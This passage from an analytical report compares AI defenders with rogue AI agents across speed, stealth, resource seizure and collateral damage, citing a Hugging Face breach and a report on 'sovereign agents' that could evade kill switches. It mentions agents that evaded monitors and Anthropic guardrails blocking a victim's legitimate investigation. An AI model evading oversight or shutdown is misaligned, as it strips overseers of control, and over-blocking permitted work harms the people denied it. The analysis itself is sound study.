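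In the United States, a government task force discussed in November how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks. The law that supports such information-sharing was due to expire the following month (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). None of these announcements proposes AI that would pursue rogue agents across other people's machines. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) does cover a report on a threat that might prompt such a proposal, agents that nobody could switch off and that would endanger national security. The agencies most likely to build AI to pursue them are also the least likely to announce it, and a secret programme wouldn't appear in this coverage.

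### The four traits in these cases

Speed is the one trait in which there is some evidence that AI defenders come to resemble the agents they fight. Hugging Face's conflict with AI agents led it to use AI to read its logs in hours, because its opponent was fast, and then to arrange for somebody to be woken within minutes. But the company would probably have adopted AI for log analysis anyway, as other security teams were doing, and staff still carried out the removal. JetStream's software goes further by blocking agents without waiting for a person. Its makers designed it that way for customers whose agents are mostly faulty rather than hostile, so the convenience of automation may explain the design just as well as an arms race does.

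There is no evidence that the defenders became stealthier. Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly within three days of the agents' last recorded action there, and later published a detailed timeline. Its business depends on other people's trust, as did its chances of getting help from OpenAI and Modal. Some agents have already tried to evade monitors, so monitoring could become more secretive if agents learned to recognise it. An operator who hid a monitor from a company's own agents would be using stealth against the agents but not against the machine's owner.

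No defender openly seized resources either. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on machines it already had, and OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues free use of its models for the investigation, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. Vermeer hoped a constrained enforcer would have this advantage. It is unclear how the defenders got the logs from the outside machine, and only Hugging Face, Modal and Modal's customer are in a position to say.

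Tolerance of collateral damage is the hardest to judge. None of the accounts above describes an AI defender damaging a bystander's computer, but most come from companies describing their own products or responses, and they give no figures for healthy agents stopped by mistake. A faulty quarantine rule sent to many customers at once could cause widespread disruption, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did in 2024. The clearest harm from an automated safeguard in these cases was to Hugging Face, when Anthropic's guardrails blocked it from investigating an attack it had suffered. Anthropic had shown a tolerance of collateral damage by making its classifiers stricter to stop more attackers, knowing they would also stop some legitimate work.
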